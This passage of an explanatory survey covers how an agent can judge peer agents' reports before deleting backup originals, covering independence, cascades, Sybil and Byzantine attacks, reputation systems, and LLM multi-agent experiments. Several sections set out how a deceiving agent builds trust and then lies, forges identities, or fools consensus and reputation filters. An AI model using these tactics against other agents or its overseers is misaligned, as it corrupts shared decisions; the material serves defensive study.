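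If each peer inspected the server itself and decided for itself what to say, the agent can multiply the three ratios. The result is about 286, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.997. Multiplying is correct only if the reports are independent. Bovens and Hartmann define this to mean that, once we fix whether the claim is true, the probability that one source reports it doesn't depend on what the others report. When n equally reliable sources of this kind all report the same claim, their formula gives:

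new credence = a / [a + (1 − a)xⁿ]

Here a is the old credence and x is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of a single report, or about 0.15 in this case.

Now suppose only one peer inspected the server and the other two repeat what it told them. They would repeat a false report just as they would a true one, so their reports add no evidence once the agent has heard the original, and the ratio stays at 6.6.

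Finally, suppose that either all three peers are honest or one deceiver runs them all. If the backup is complete, the agent hears "complete" three times with probability 0.9 × 0.95³ + 0.1, or 0.872. If it is incomplete, the probability is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1, or just over 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8.7. Three honest peers would almost never all make the same mistake, so nearly all of the second probability comes from the possibility of a deceiver, who can produce three false reports as easily as one.

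| How the peers are related | Likelihood ratio | Credence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 286 | 0.997 |
| One original report and two relays | 6.6 | 0.87 |
| All honest, or one deceiver runs all three | 8.7 | 0.90 |

How much the agent should update on agreement therefore depends on how independent the peers are. Suppose the agent starts from even odds and needs a credence of 0.99 before it deletes the originals. It can reach that credence only if the peers are independent, and even a small doubt about their independence can keep it below the threshold. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that one party runs all three peers, the ratio falls from 286 to about 68 and the credence falls to 0.986.

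When one deceiver may run all the peers, a unanimous report from many peers can be weaker evidence than a report from one. Each honest peer errs 5% of the time, so twenty honest peers would all say "complete" after only 36% of complete backups, whereas twenty peers run by the deceiver would always say it. A unanimous report from twenty peers therefore has a ratio of 4.2, which is lower than a single peer's. Dissent can strengthen the evidence. If two of three peers say "complete" and one says "failed", the agent can rule out this deceiver, which never says "failed", and the ratio is 19, compared with 8.7 when all three say "complete". A more careful deceiver would have one of its peers dissent.

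### Shared evidence

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. It adds an intermediate case, in which two different newspapers rely on the same wire report. They provide more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two newspapers that did their own reporting.

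Honest peers can be in the same position. If three of them read the same log, their agreement is worth no more than one reading of it, because an error in the log would mislead all three. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates agents that receive more and more reports derived from a single piece of evidence. An agent that assumes the reports are independent becomes steadily more overconfident, while one that accounts for their common origin stays well calibrated.

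A relayed report is even weaker evidence if the agent never hears the original. Suppose honest relays accurately repeat what the first peer said, but one relay in ten is a deceiver that says "complete" whatever it heard. The ratio then drops from 6.6 to 4.2, and a second relay lowers it to 3.1.

The common origin may be hard to see, because agents summarise what they read and pass on the summaries. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed and could repeat an unverified connection between pieces of evidence as though someone had verified it. Acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50% both when the group decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

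Such a record helps only if it is accurate. A peer that merely relays a report can claim to have inspected the server itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim.

### How honest agents stop adding information

Agents can also lose their independence by listening to one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which an individual does best to follow those who acted earlier, whatever the individual's own information suggests.

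To fit their model to the example, suppose that honest agents announce in turn whether they think the backup is complete. At the start, both answers are equally likely. Each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier announcements but not the clues behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first agent follows its clue and announces, say, "complete". The second agent announces "complete" too if its clue agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two clues then cancel out. If the second agent also says "complete", the third can infer that the first clue pointed to "complete" and that the second probably did, which together give odds of about 3 to 1 for "complete". If the third agent's own clue points to "failed", the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, which still favours "complete", so it says "complete" whatever its clue.

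The fourth agent learns nothing from the third agent's announcement, so it is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. A thousand agents may agree based on only two clues, or on one clue and a coin toss.

All of these agents have reasoned correctly and said what they believe. Yet by Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, a long line of such agents settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% for one agent with one clue. If 11 agents had each announced their own clue, a majority vote would have been wrong only 8% of the time.

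A liar who reports first in a sequence does far more damage than one liar in a vote. Suppose the backup has failed, but the first peer lies and says "complete", and the others assume it is honest. If the second agent also says "complete", a false cascade begins. This happens 65% of the time, either because the agent's clue is misleading or because its coin lands that way. Overall, the lie raises the chance of a false cascade from 25% to 74%.

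Cascades are also easy to break, at least among agents that understand them. The odds in favor of "complete" stay at 3 to 1 however many agents join, so one public report of "failed" with a likelihood ratio of 19 outweighs a thousand announcements of "complete". An agent that counted those announcements as independent would dismiss the report.

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a group whose members see all the earlier clues. In that group, contrary clues accumulate, and enough of them will change the group's mind. A peer that reports what it saw, as well as what it concluded, therefore gives later agents evidence they can add to their own. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), social influence does not necessarily produce a cascade unless the agents' choices feed back into the signal that others see.

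### One party with many identities

A deceiver can control three peers by registering three times, without corrupting anyone. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the name "Sybil attack" to this forging of multiple identities, which undermines any system that relies on asking several participants in case one is faulty.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a seller whose agents bid and comment in an online auction to make demand look strong. A buyer infers that the item must be valuable, though no new evidence about it has appeared. They call this manufactured consensus. Reputation can be manipulated too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that uses three of its identities to report good experiences with a fourth.

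An agent that knows its peers only through messages can't easily show that two identities belong to different parties. Douceur argues that the only direct proof is a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two demanding puzzles at once. Even then, a party with ten times the minimum computing power can pose as ten parties. If the agent tests identities one after another, a single party can reuse its computers and pose as any number.

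Vouching doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent accepts any newcomer that three accepted identities vouch for, a party that controls three such identities can add as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination.

A company that starts all the agents in its own system can act as that authority. It then knows how many agents there are, but the agents may still share a log, a model or an error.

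### When a peer tells different agents different things

So far, everyone has heard the same reports. But a peer could tell one agent that the backup is complete and another that it failed, so that the first deletes the originals while the second still relies on them. A Byzantine agent is a participant that may behave in any way, including telling different agents different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them are traitors.

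They reduce the problem to one sender passing a value to several receivers, and require that:

1. all honest receivers settle on the same value
2. if the sender is honest, they settle on the value it sent

They assume that messages arrive, that receivers know who sent each one, and that receivers can notice when a message is missing.

With three participants, one Byzantine agent is enough to make this impossible. Suppose the sender tells Anne "complete", and Bill tells her that the sender told him "failed". Either Bill is lying about an honest sender, or the sender told them different things. If the sender is honest, condition 2 requires Anne to settle on "complete". She sees the same messages in both cases, so she must settle on "complete" in both. By the same reasoning, Bill must settle on "failed" whenever the sender tells him "failed". If a Byzantine sender tells them different things,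 they therefore settle on different values, which violates condition 1.

Adding a fourth participant, Carol, makes a solution possible:

1. The sender gives its value to Anne, Bill and Carol.
2. Each of them tells the other two what it received.
3. Each takes the majority of its three values, or "failed" if there is no majority. A missing message also counts as "failed".

Suppose the sender is honest and says "complete", but Carol falsely tells the others that she heard "failed". Anne hears "complete" from both the sender and Bill, and "failed" from Carol, so she settles on "complete". Bill does the same.

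If the sender is Byzantine, the three receivers are all honest, so after they exchange what they heard, they all have the same values, whatever the sender told each of them. For example, if the sender tells Anne and Bill "complete" and Carol "failed", all three end up with two values of "complete" and one of "failed", and they settle on "complete".

In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 participants to withstand m Byzantine agents. If some procedure worked with only 3m, three participants could each simulate a third of the group. One Byzantine participant would then control at most m simulated members, which the procedure could withstand, so three participants could withstand one Byzantine agent, which we have just seen is impossible. Lamport and colleagues prove the same bound for generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, so accepting approximate agreement doesn't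 reduce the number of participants needed.

Their procedure for larger m is recursive, with each receiver passing on its value by running the version for m − 1. The number of messages grows quickly. The last round alone takes 6 messages for one Byzantine agent among 4 participants, 120 for two among 7, and 3,024 for three among 10. Each identity also counts separately toward the bound, so a single party that runs four of the ten participants can defeat a procedure designed to withstand three.

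### What signatures change

The three-participant problem arises because Bill can misreport what the sender told him. Signed messages prevent this. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge an honest participant's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can verify a signature.

Suppose the sender signs "complete" for Anne and "failed" for Bill, and they forward the signed messages to each other. Both then have two contradictory statements that only the sender could have signed, so they know the sender is Byzantine. They apply the same rule, such as defaulting to "failed", and agree. If the sender is honest and signs only "complete", Bill can't forge a signed "failed" to show Anne. With signatures, honest participants can agree no matter how many of the others are Byzantine.

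Signatures also make relays more useful. A report from the relay that might be a deceiver had a likelihood ratio of 4.2. If that relay passes on a "complete" that the first peer signed, the agent knows that the first peer said it, and the ratio returns to 6.6. The ratio can't rise further, because the signature shows only who made the report, and a deceiver can sign a false one. Signatures don't stop Sybil attacks either, since one party can create many signing keys.

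### Agreement on something false

In the four-participant example with a Byzantine sender, the three honest agents all settle on "complete". The procedure has worked as designed, but the backup may still have failed. The same can happen when an honest sender misreads the log.

Byzantine agreement ensures that honest agents agree, but not that what they agree on is true. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that when computers take readings from a faulty device, their solution guarantees only that all the working processors use the same reading. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices.

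The agents can likewise run the procedure once for each of the three peers that report on the backup. Every honest agent will then hold the same three reports, and none will delete the originals because a peer told it something different from what it told the others. The procedure can't help them decide whether those reports have a combined ratio of 286 or 8.7.

### Agreement among language-model agents

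The classical results concern programs that follow a fixed procedure exactly, but language-model agents often fail to agree even when nobody is trying to stop them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, each starting with a number between 0 and 50, try to settle on one of their starting numbers. No number was better than another. With no Byzantine agents present, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds.

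With no Byzantine agents present, the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions didn't mention such agents. Warning that some might be present made agreement harder, and the success rate fell to 59.1%. In runs with real Byzantine agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value.

A classical filter helps with this task. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents, all running on a small Llama model, play a similar game. With two Byzantine agents added, well within the 3m + 1 bound, the honest agents agreed in 1 of 10 runs. When the researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest numbers each agent received, the honest agents agreed in all 10. The Byzantine agents were told to push towards the extremes, which are the values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler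 adversary could propose values inside the honest range.

This filter only works on reports that can be ranked from lowest to highest, such as numbers, so it can't be applied to a paragraph explaining why the backup is probably fine. Two honest agents with the same evidence will also seldom write the same paragraph. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to filter explanations by meaning. They used a model that represents each text as a direction, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and rejected explanations too far from the centre of the group.

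The filter rejected explanations more than 0.65 radians from the centre, but a tenth of honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away. Corrupted explanations, which kept the honest verdict and changed only the reasoning, were typically 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. When the researchers loosened the limit to reject only 5% of honest explanations, the filter caught at most 8% of corrupted ones, while a simple comparison of wording caught 38% to 80%. Requiring a tighter output format made the honest explanations about twenty times less spread out, so that corrupted ones stood out. Agents that need to compare reports may therefore do better with fixed fields, such as the job's identifier, its finishing time and the number of files copied, than with prose.

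Fixed fields would also show when peers agree only in wording. Two peers may both say "complete" when one means last night's backup and the other means last week's. Xu and colleagues point out that a record of the majority verdict looks the same whether or not the agents' reasons are compatible.

Some systems give more weight to agents that express more confidence in their answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this relies on Byzantine agents to report their confidence honestly. Its method has the receiver estimate the sender's confidence instead.

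Even the rule for counting votes can be a weakness. Xu and colleagues found that their own protocol could let two Byzantine agents decide the outcome, although it had ten participants and the bound requires only seven. Five of the eight honest agents voted that the evidence was insufficient, and the other three voted for a different verdict. The two Byzantine agents voted with the minority, which tied the vote at five all, and the published tie-break rule favoured the minority's verdict. The protocol then certified that verdict as the group's considered agreement. The researchers fixed this by requiring a winning margin of at least one vote.

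## Can an agent learn whom to trust from past reports?

Agreement procedures treat all peers alike, but an agent that has dealt with a peer before can also check whether that peer's earlier reports were accurate. The simplest way to use this record is to count the accurate and inaccurate reports.

### Counting true reports

Suppose the agent has checked 20 of a peer's reports and found that 18 were true. If it started out treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it should now expect:

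expected reliability = (true reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2) = 19/22 ≈ 0.86

If the agent initially gives the backup a 0.5 chance of being complete, the peer's next report of "complete" raises that credence to 0.86. After twenty reports, the peer's reliability could still easily be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97. Even a peer with a perfect record would need 98 true reports before one more could raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.99.

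*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Beta Reputation, a version of this count that Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002. Beta Reputation also allows partial credit, as Olsson's rule in effect does.

A single total doesn't show which kind of report a peer tends to get wrong. Suppose ten of the 20 reports were "complete" and ten were "failed", and both false ones were "complete". If the agent counts the two kinds separately, the peer's expected reliability is 9/12, or 0.75, when it says "complete" and 11/12, or 0.92, when it says "failed". An agent that is about to delete files because a peer said "complete" needs the 0.75 figure.

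The count also depends on the agent finding out whether each report was true. If the agent deletes some originals after a peer falsely reports "complete", it may not learn of the error until somebody needs one of the files, and until then the record won't include the lie. The agent can avoid the wait by scoring reports on how well they agree with its own beliefs, but an honest peer can then lose the agent's trust by contradicting a false belief, as happens under Olsson's rule.

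The record must also belong to one peer. A peer with a bad record can return under a new name, and the formula gives any newcomer an expected reliability of 0.5. A developer can also replace the model behind a peer and keep the name, which leaves the new model with the old one's record.

Finally, relying on the count means assuming that the peer will behave as it did before. A peer with a motive to lie may behave differently when more is at stake.

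### Cashing in a good record

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust a peer whose motives are uncertain. The peer may be a friend, which shares the agent's goals, or an enemy. Only the peer's actions can show that it is reliable, so even an enemy has a reason to behave reliably for a while and then exploit the agent's trust when it would benefit from doing so.

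Suppose a peer will make two reports, the first about some scratch files and the second about the originals. If the peer is an enemy, it gains 1 when the agent believes a lie about the scratch files and 100 when the agent believes a lie about the originals. The agent learns the truth after each report and trusts the peer until it catches a lie.

If the enemy lies about the scratch files, it gains 1 and the agent ignores it afterwards. If it tells the truth, it gains nothing now but can gain 100 later. It therefore tells the truth about the scratch files and lies about the originals. With more reports, the enemy would tell the truth until the most valuable opportunity to lie came up.

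The agent can't learn from the first report which kind of peer it has, because a friend and an enemy would both have told the truth about the scratch files. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1. If the agent initially assigned a 10% probability to the peer being an enemy, it should still assign 10% after one true report about scratch files, or after 20. Simple counting would have raised the peer's expected reliability from 0.5 to 21/22, or about 0.95, after those 20 reports.

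According to Sobel, someone becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. The value matters because an enemy that tells the truth about something important gives up a chance to deceive. A true report on a matter worth 50 shows that the peer is either a friend or an enemy waiting for a chance worth more than 50. The agent then has some reason to trust the peer on matters worth up to 50, but less on a matter worth 100.

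In this theory, even an enemy reports truthfully as long as a bigger opportunity to deceive lies ahead, so the agent can use its reports. Sobel sees this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The risk of deception is greatest when the stakes are unusually high or when the peer is about to leave the system and no longer needs its reputation.

### Adjusting the count

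One remedy is to estimate a peer's reliability separately for low-stakes and high-stakes reports. Suppose 17 of the peer's 20 reports were about scratch files, and 16 of those were true. The other three were about files that mattered, and two of those were true. The agent should expect a reliability of 17/19, or 0.89, on scratch files but only 3/5, or 0.6, on files that matter. The second figure is more relevant to the originals, but it is based on only three reports, and a peer that has never reported on anything important has no such record.

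Another remedy is to discount old reports. For example, the agent can multiply both counts by 0.9 before it adds each new report. If a peer tells the truth 100 times and then lies five times, its estimated reliability is 0.94 with the plain count and 0.58 with the discounted count. Discounting limits how long a liar can stay trusted because of its earlier true reports, and it helps when a peer's model has changed. It does nothing to stop the first lie. It also lets a liar regain trust quickly, since ten more true reports would raise the estimate to 0.80.

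The agent can also cap a peer's influence by never letting q, the probability that the peer is a deceiver, fall below 0.05, however good the peer's record. The 1/q ceiling then limits any single report's likelihood ratio to 20, so one report can't take the agent from even odds to a credence of 0.99, even if the peer is trustworthy.

### Halving the weight of peers that err

All these estimates depend on assumptions about how peers behave. The weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth analysed in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994), makes none. It works as follows:

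1. Give every peer a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the peers that say "complete" and of those that say "failed", and go with the larger total.
3. When the truth comes out, halve the weight of every peer that was wrong.
4. Use the new weights for the next question.

If there are n peers and the best of them makes m mistakes, the agent makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. The proof compares the best peer's weight with the total weight. Whenever the agent errs, the peers that were wrong hold at least half the total. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of it, so after M mistakes the total is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. The best peer has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't exceed the total:

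(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ

M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ n)

With eight peers, the best of which is wrong twice, the agent makes at most 12 mistakes, no matter how many questions it faces. The proof doesn't require the other seven peers to be honest or independent, so the limit holds even if they collude. False identities raise the limit only slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of peers. If a liar had registered another 1,000 identities at the start, the limit would be 28.

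The agent doesn't need to know which peer is best, but at least one peer has to be good, and the agent has to learn the truth after every question.

The limit helps little when a single mistake is ruinous, because it doesn't control when the mistakes happen. Suppose seven peers collude and the eighth is always right. The seven tell the truth about scratch files 100 times and keep their full weights. Then they all lie about the originals, and the agent follows them by 7 to 1. If they keep lying, their combined weight halves each time, to 3.5, 1.75 and then 0.875, so the honest peer prevails from the fourth lie onwards, when the originals are already gone.

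If at least one peer is always right, an agent that can wait has a safer rule. It deletes files only when all the peers it hasn't caught in a false report agree that the backup is complete. If they disagree, it inspects the server and drops those that were wrong. The peer that is always right is never dropped, so the remaining peers can't be unanimous about something false. Each disagreement removes at least one peer, so with eight peers the agent needs at most seven inspections. This rule makes no mistakes, but it fails if every peer sometimes errs, whereas weighted majority only gets gradually worse.

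### Limiting the damage a manipulator can do

In *The Influence Limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) cap the harm each participant can do. They designed the method for recommender systems, where sellers may create false accounts to praise their own products, but it also works for peers' reports.

Each peer has a reputation R, which starts close to 0, and its influence is R or 1, whichever is smaller. When it makes a report, the agent works out the credence it would reach if it accepted the report in the normal way, then moves only part of the distance:

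new credence = (1 − influence) × old credence + influence × credence on full acceptance

Once the truth is known, the agent updates the peer's reputation:

change in R = influence × (squared error of old credence − squared error on full acceptance)

A credence's error is its distance from the truth value, which is 1 if the backup was complete and 0 if it wasn't.

Suppose the agent's credence is 0.5, fully accepting a peer's report of "complete" would raise it to 0.95, and the peer's reputation is 0.01. The report then raises the credence only to 0.5045. If the report is true, the peer's reputation rises by a quarter, to about 0.0125. If it is false, the reputation falls by almost two thirds, to about 0.0035. A peer that told the truth every time in this situation would need 21 reports to gain full influence.

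A peer's report never does more harm than the reputation the peer loses for it, because when the agent moves a fraction of the way towards a wrong credence, its squared error rises by at most that fraction of what moving all the way would add. Since reputation can't fall below 0, a peer can do at most 0.01 more harm than good over its whole history. It can still build up a reputation and then lie, but only after it has improved the agent's beliefs by nearly as much as the lie worsens them.

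That guarantee counts an error about scratch files the same as an error about the originals, so the enemy in the earlier example could still gain overall. The agent can prevent this by multiplying each error by its stakes, with the largest possible stake set to 1. If scratch files matter a hundredth as much as the originals, a peer would need about 1,860 true reports about scratch files, instead of 21, to gain full influence.

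A liar with 100 identities can do 100 times as much unearned harm as a liar with one, so the more identities a liar could create, the smaller the starting reputation has to be. Reducing it makes honest newcomers wait longer, though not in proportion. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the number of true reports an honest peer needs to gain full influence, from 21 to 42. Until then, the agent makes little use of what that peer knows.

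Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent member can do. In the worst case, each member's total loss doesn't depend on the size of the community and grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the loss per interaction shrinks over time. The guarantee holds for every group of honest members at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share one system. Like the weighted majority bound, it limits the total loss but doesn't rule out any particular bad interaction.

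### Weighting language-model agents by reputation

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers have begun to weight the agents' answers, some with methods that use no record of which answers were right or wrong.

In Sun, Zhao and colleagues' *CortexDebate* (2025), each agent reads only the peers that should help it most. The method gives each peer a weight based on a formula for trust between people:

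weight = credibility × reliability × intimacy / self-orientation

The terms have unusual meanings here. Credibility depends on the size of the peer's model and the amount of its training data. Reliability is the peer's average confidence in its own answers, which the method first limits to between 0.3 and 0.8. Intimacy is higher when the peer's answers have differed more from the reader's, because Sun and colleagues want agents to read views unlike their own. Self-orientation is higher for a peer that has taken part in fewer exchanges. Each agent reads the peers whose weight is at least average, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

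With five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the method averaged 69.4% on eight sets of questions. A debate in which every agent read all the others scored 60.5%. Weighting peers only by their confidence in themselves scored 62.1%, and having the agents rate one another scored 66.7%.

All the agents in these tests were trying to answer correctly. The method works without feedback on which answers were right, so it is easy to use but cannot detect a liar. A Byzantine agent could raise its weight by claiming to be confident, disagreeing often and joining every exchange.

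*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses past outcomes to set an agent's confidence in each peer. Each agent stores earlier debates, including what every peer said and whether it was correct. When a new question comes up, the agent retrieves similar debates and calculates its confidence in a peer as the share in which the peer was right, giving more weight to debates where the peer's answer resembled its current one. If a peer's answers in three past debates have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to its current answer, and the first two were right, the agent's confidence in it is (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5), or 0.75.

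The agent can't directly adjust how strongly its language model responds to a peer's words, so the method adds a note to the peer's answer, marking it as high confidence if the figure is above 0.55 and low confidence if it is below 0.45. The retrieved debates also go into the agent's prompt.

In tests with three agents and three rounds, average accuracy on four question sets rose from 57.1% in ordinary debate to 60.7% for the model Qwen2.5-7B, and from 77.1% to 78.0% for the newer Qwen3-8B. Without the confidence notes, average accuracy was 58.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76.8% for Qwen3-8B.

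The notes were most useful when a majority began with a wrong answer. On engineering questions where this happened, agents that had the right answer switched to a wrong one 41% of the time without the notes and 25.5% of the time with them. On economics questions the notes barely changed this rate, though they helped agents that began with a wrong answer correct it.

Jin and colleagues took the outcomes of past debates from the benchmarks' answer keys, and suggest that a verifier model or a test of whether code works could supply them elsewhere. They also warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce a false consensus. Comparing similar cases partly addresses Cournot's warning that a witness's reliability varies by category. But no agent in the experiments was trying to deceive, and an agent that had told the truth to build trust would get a note marking its next lie as high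 confidence.

MiniRep deals with this attack directly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of ten agents looking for the centre of a circle. Seven answer correctly, but three with excellent records give the same wrong answer, and they win if their combined weight is greater. MiniRep therefore examines the current answers before it applies the agents' records:

1. It scores each answer by its agreement with the others and by the judgement of a small language model that they trained to recognise correct answers.
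2. A second small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. The system can flag up to three of the ten answers as suspicious, which cuts their weight to a hundredth or less.
3. It adjusts each agent's historical weight up or down according to these scores.
4. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Three equal copies together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one.
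5. It selects seven agents and takes a weighted vote, or a similar combination for answers that can't be matched exactly.
6. It updates the records. An agent's recent score moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one, so it loses trust faster than it regains it.

Three of the ten agents were malicious in the attacked runs. In some attacks they all gave the same wrong answer or made different arguments for it, and in others they changed a single number or arithmetic operation in a correct answer. In two attacks they followed Sobel's pattern, behaving honestly for 30 tasks before they began to lie.

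| Task | No attack: MiniRep | No attack: best alternative | Under attack: MiniRep | Under attack: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 66.8% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Programming (share of programs that pass) | 77.8% | 79.5% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| Recognising emotions (exact matches) | 21.8% | 21.5% | 21.2% | 19.6% |

On mathematics, MiniRep beat the best alternative by about 7.5 percentage points both with and without an attack. The best alternative was Beta Reputation under attack and a simple majority vote otherwise. Because the lead was almost the same in both cases, much of it may come from recognising good answers rather than catching liars. The alternatives received the same scores from the small language model, but only after each vote, too late to use on the current question. Zhang and colleagues note that they compared complete systems and did not isolate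 the effect of reputation.

The two attacks that began after 30 honest tasks are the closest test of Sobel's problem. Zhang and colleagues report eight programming conditions with these attacks and a mix of stronger and weaker agents. MiniRep beat the best alternative by 1 to 3 points in five of them, tied in two and lost by 3 points in one. They didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. They also trained the two small models on five of the seven kinds of attack, including both delayed attacks, so a liar with a new method might do better.

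MiniRep doesn't need to learn the true answer after each task, because the small language model judges the agents' answers instead. This works only if an answer contains something the model can judge. All ten agents had the same question and evidence, so the system could find an error in a calculation. When only one peer can see the backup server, a false report of "complete" looks exactly like a true one, and the system would have little besides the peer's record to judge it by.

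## How does one false report spread through a group of language-model agents?

Agents that can't check a peer's report may pass it on. Suppose four agents work in sequence, and each reads only what the one before it wrote. The first says that the backup job finished, the second that the files are safe, and the third that the original files are redundant. The fourth then deletes the originals. If the backup failed, the fourth agent has acted on a false report it never saw, because the message it read didn't mention the backup server or which agent had checked it.

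### Pipelines

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from a pipeline that writes financial reports. The first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second uses this figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. The third attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. The fourth, a reviewer without access to the company's filings, finds the report consistent and approves it.

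Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the first agent's output to measure how hard such errors are to spot. They had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims at each stage, without giving it the correct figures. It flagged 72% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 51% in the final report. Models caught wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a cost that is 13% too high still looks plausible.

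If each of four agents independently did its part correctly 95% of the time, all four would be correct 81% of the time. *Maat* (2026) treats this kind of calculation as only a rough guide, because the agents' errors aren't independent. Later agents take a wrong value as authoritative and build on it, so an invented discount leads to an incorrect invoice.

A report can also lose its uncertainty as agents pass it on. Suppose an agent's credence that the backup is complete is 0.7, but its form allows only "complete" or "failed". If it enters "complete", the next agent doesn't receive the 0.7. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how later agents treat the uncertain choice as a stable premise. Li and colleagues add that agents may store unverified claims and reuse them, so a false report can remain in use after the task it came from has ended.

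The claim itself may also change as agents pass it on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each through a chain of five agents. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none had any evidence to verify the claim with. When all five agents ran on the same model, 63% of the final versions still meant the same as the original. In a chain of five different models, only 31% did, and 21% contradicted the original. Much of the change in the mixed chain happened at the fourth agent, where the share of versions that kept the original meaning fell from 79% to 42%. The models always ran in the same order, so this drop may have come from the fourth model itself or from text that was already hard to summarise when it arrived.

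Cao and Dou then attached a provenance record to each claim, showing its source, the evidence for it, whether anything supported it and which agents had handled it. In chains that used a single model, at least 96% of versions now kept their meaning at every stage. Part of the improvement may have come from having the agents fill in a structured form instead of writing free text. All the models were also small. A relay that preserves meaning also preserves lies, but with such a record the last agent in the backup example could at least see that the only support for "the originals are redundant" is one peer's word.

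Singh and Pawar tried checking figures between agents in a pipeline running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without checks, 61% of the planted errors reached the final report. A program that compared each agent's figures with the correct ones and passed corrections to the next agent reduced this to 16%. Running the program only at the end reduced it to 58%, but the comparison is unfair because no agent was left to make corrections. The check after the first agent caught 75% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 77%, so nearly all the benefit came from checking the figures before other agents used them.

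### The turnip in the pantry

None of those errors came from a liar, but *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one member of a group lies. It used TIDE, a set of 120 puzzles in which five agents have to work out where an object ended up.

In one of them, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Nobody sees all three moves:

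- Amelia sees only her own move.
- Ella sees where the turnip started and Amelia's move.
- Mason sees where it started, leaves, and returns in time for Hannah's move.
- Hannah sees her own move and Lucas's.
- Lucas sees only his own move.

No agent can be sure of the answer alone. Lucas knows he put the turnip in the pantry, but not whether somebody moved it afterwards. But Lucas, Mason and either Amelia or Ella can together reconstruct the whole sequence without Hannah's help.

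Hannah is the key witness. In the honest version, she reports what she saw. In the lying version, she adds one invented move, saying the turnip went from the pantry back to the bottle. Mason's honest account partly supports the lie, because he last saw the turnip in the bottle. A third of the puzzles use this kind of lie. In another third, the key witness claims to have kept watching for longer than she did, and in the rest she claims that an old report reached her after the last move.

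All five agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Each agent voted privately for a location or "unknown" before hearing from the others, again after reading everyone's testimony, and then after each of three rounds of discussion. In both versions, Yan and colleagues excluded the key witness's vote and counted a majority when at least three of the other four agents agreed. The table shows the final votes in 360 honest runs and 360 runs with a liar.

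| Final result | Key witness honest | Key witness lying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for some other location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

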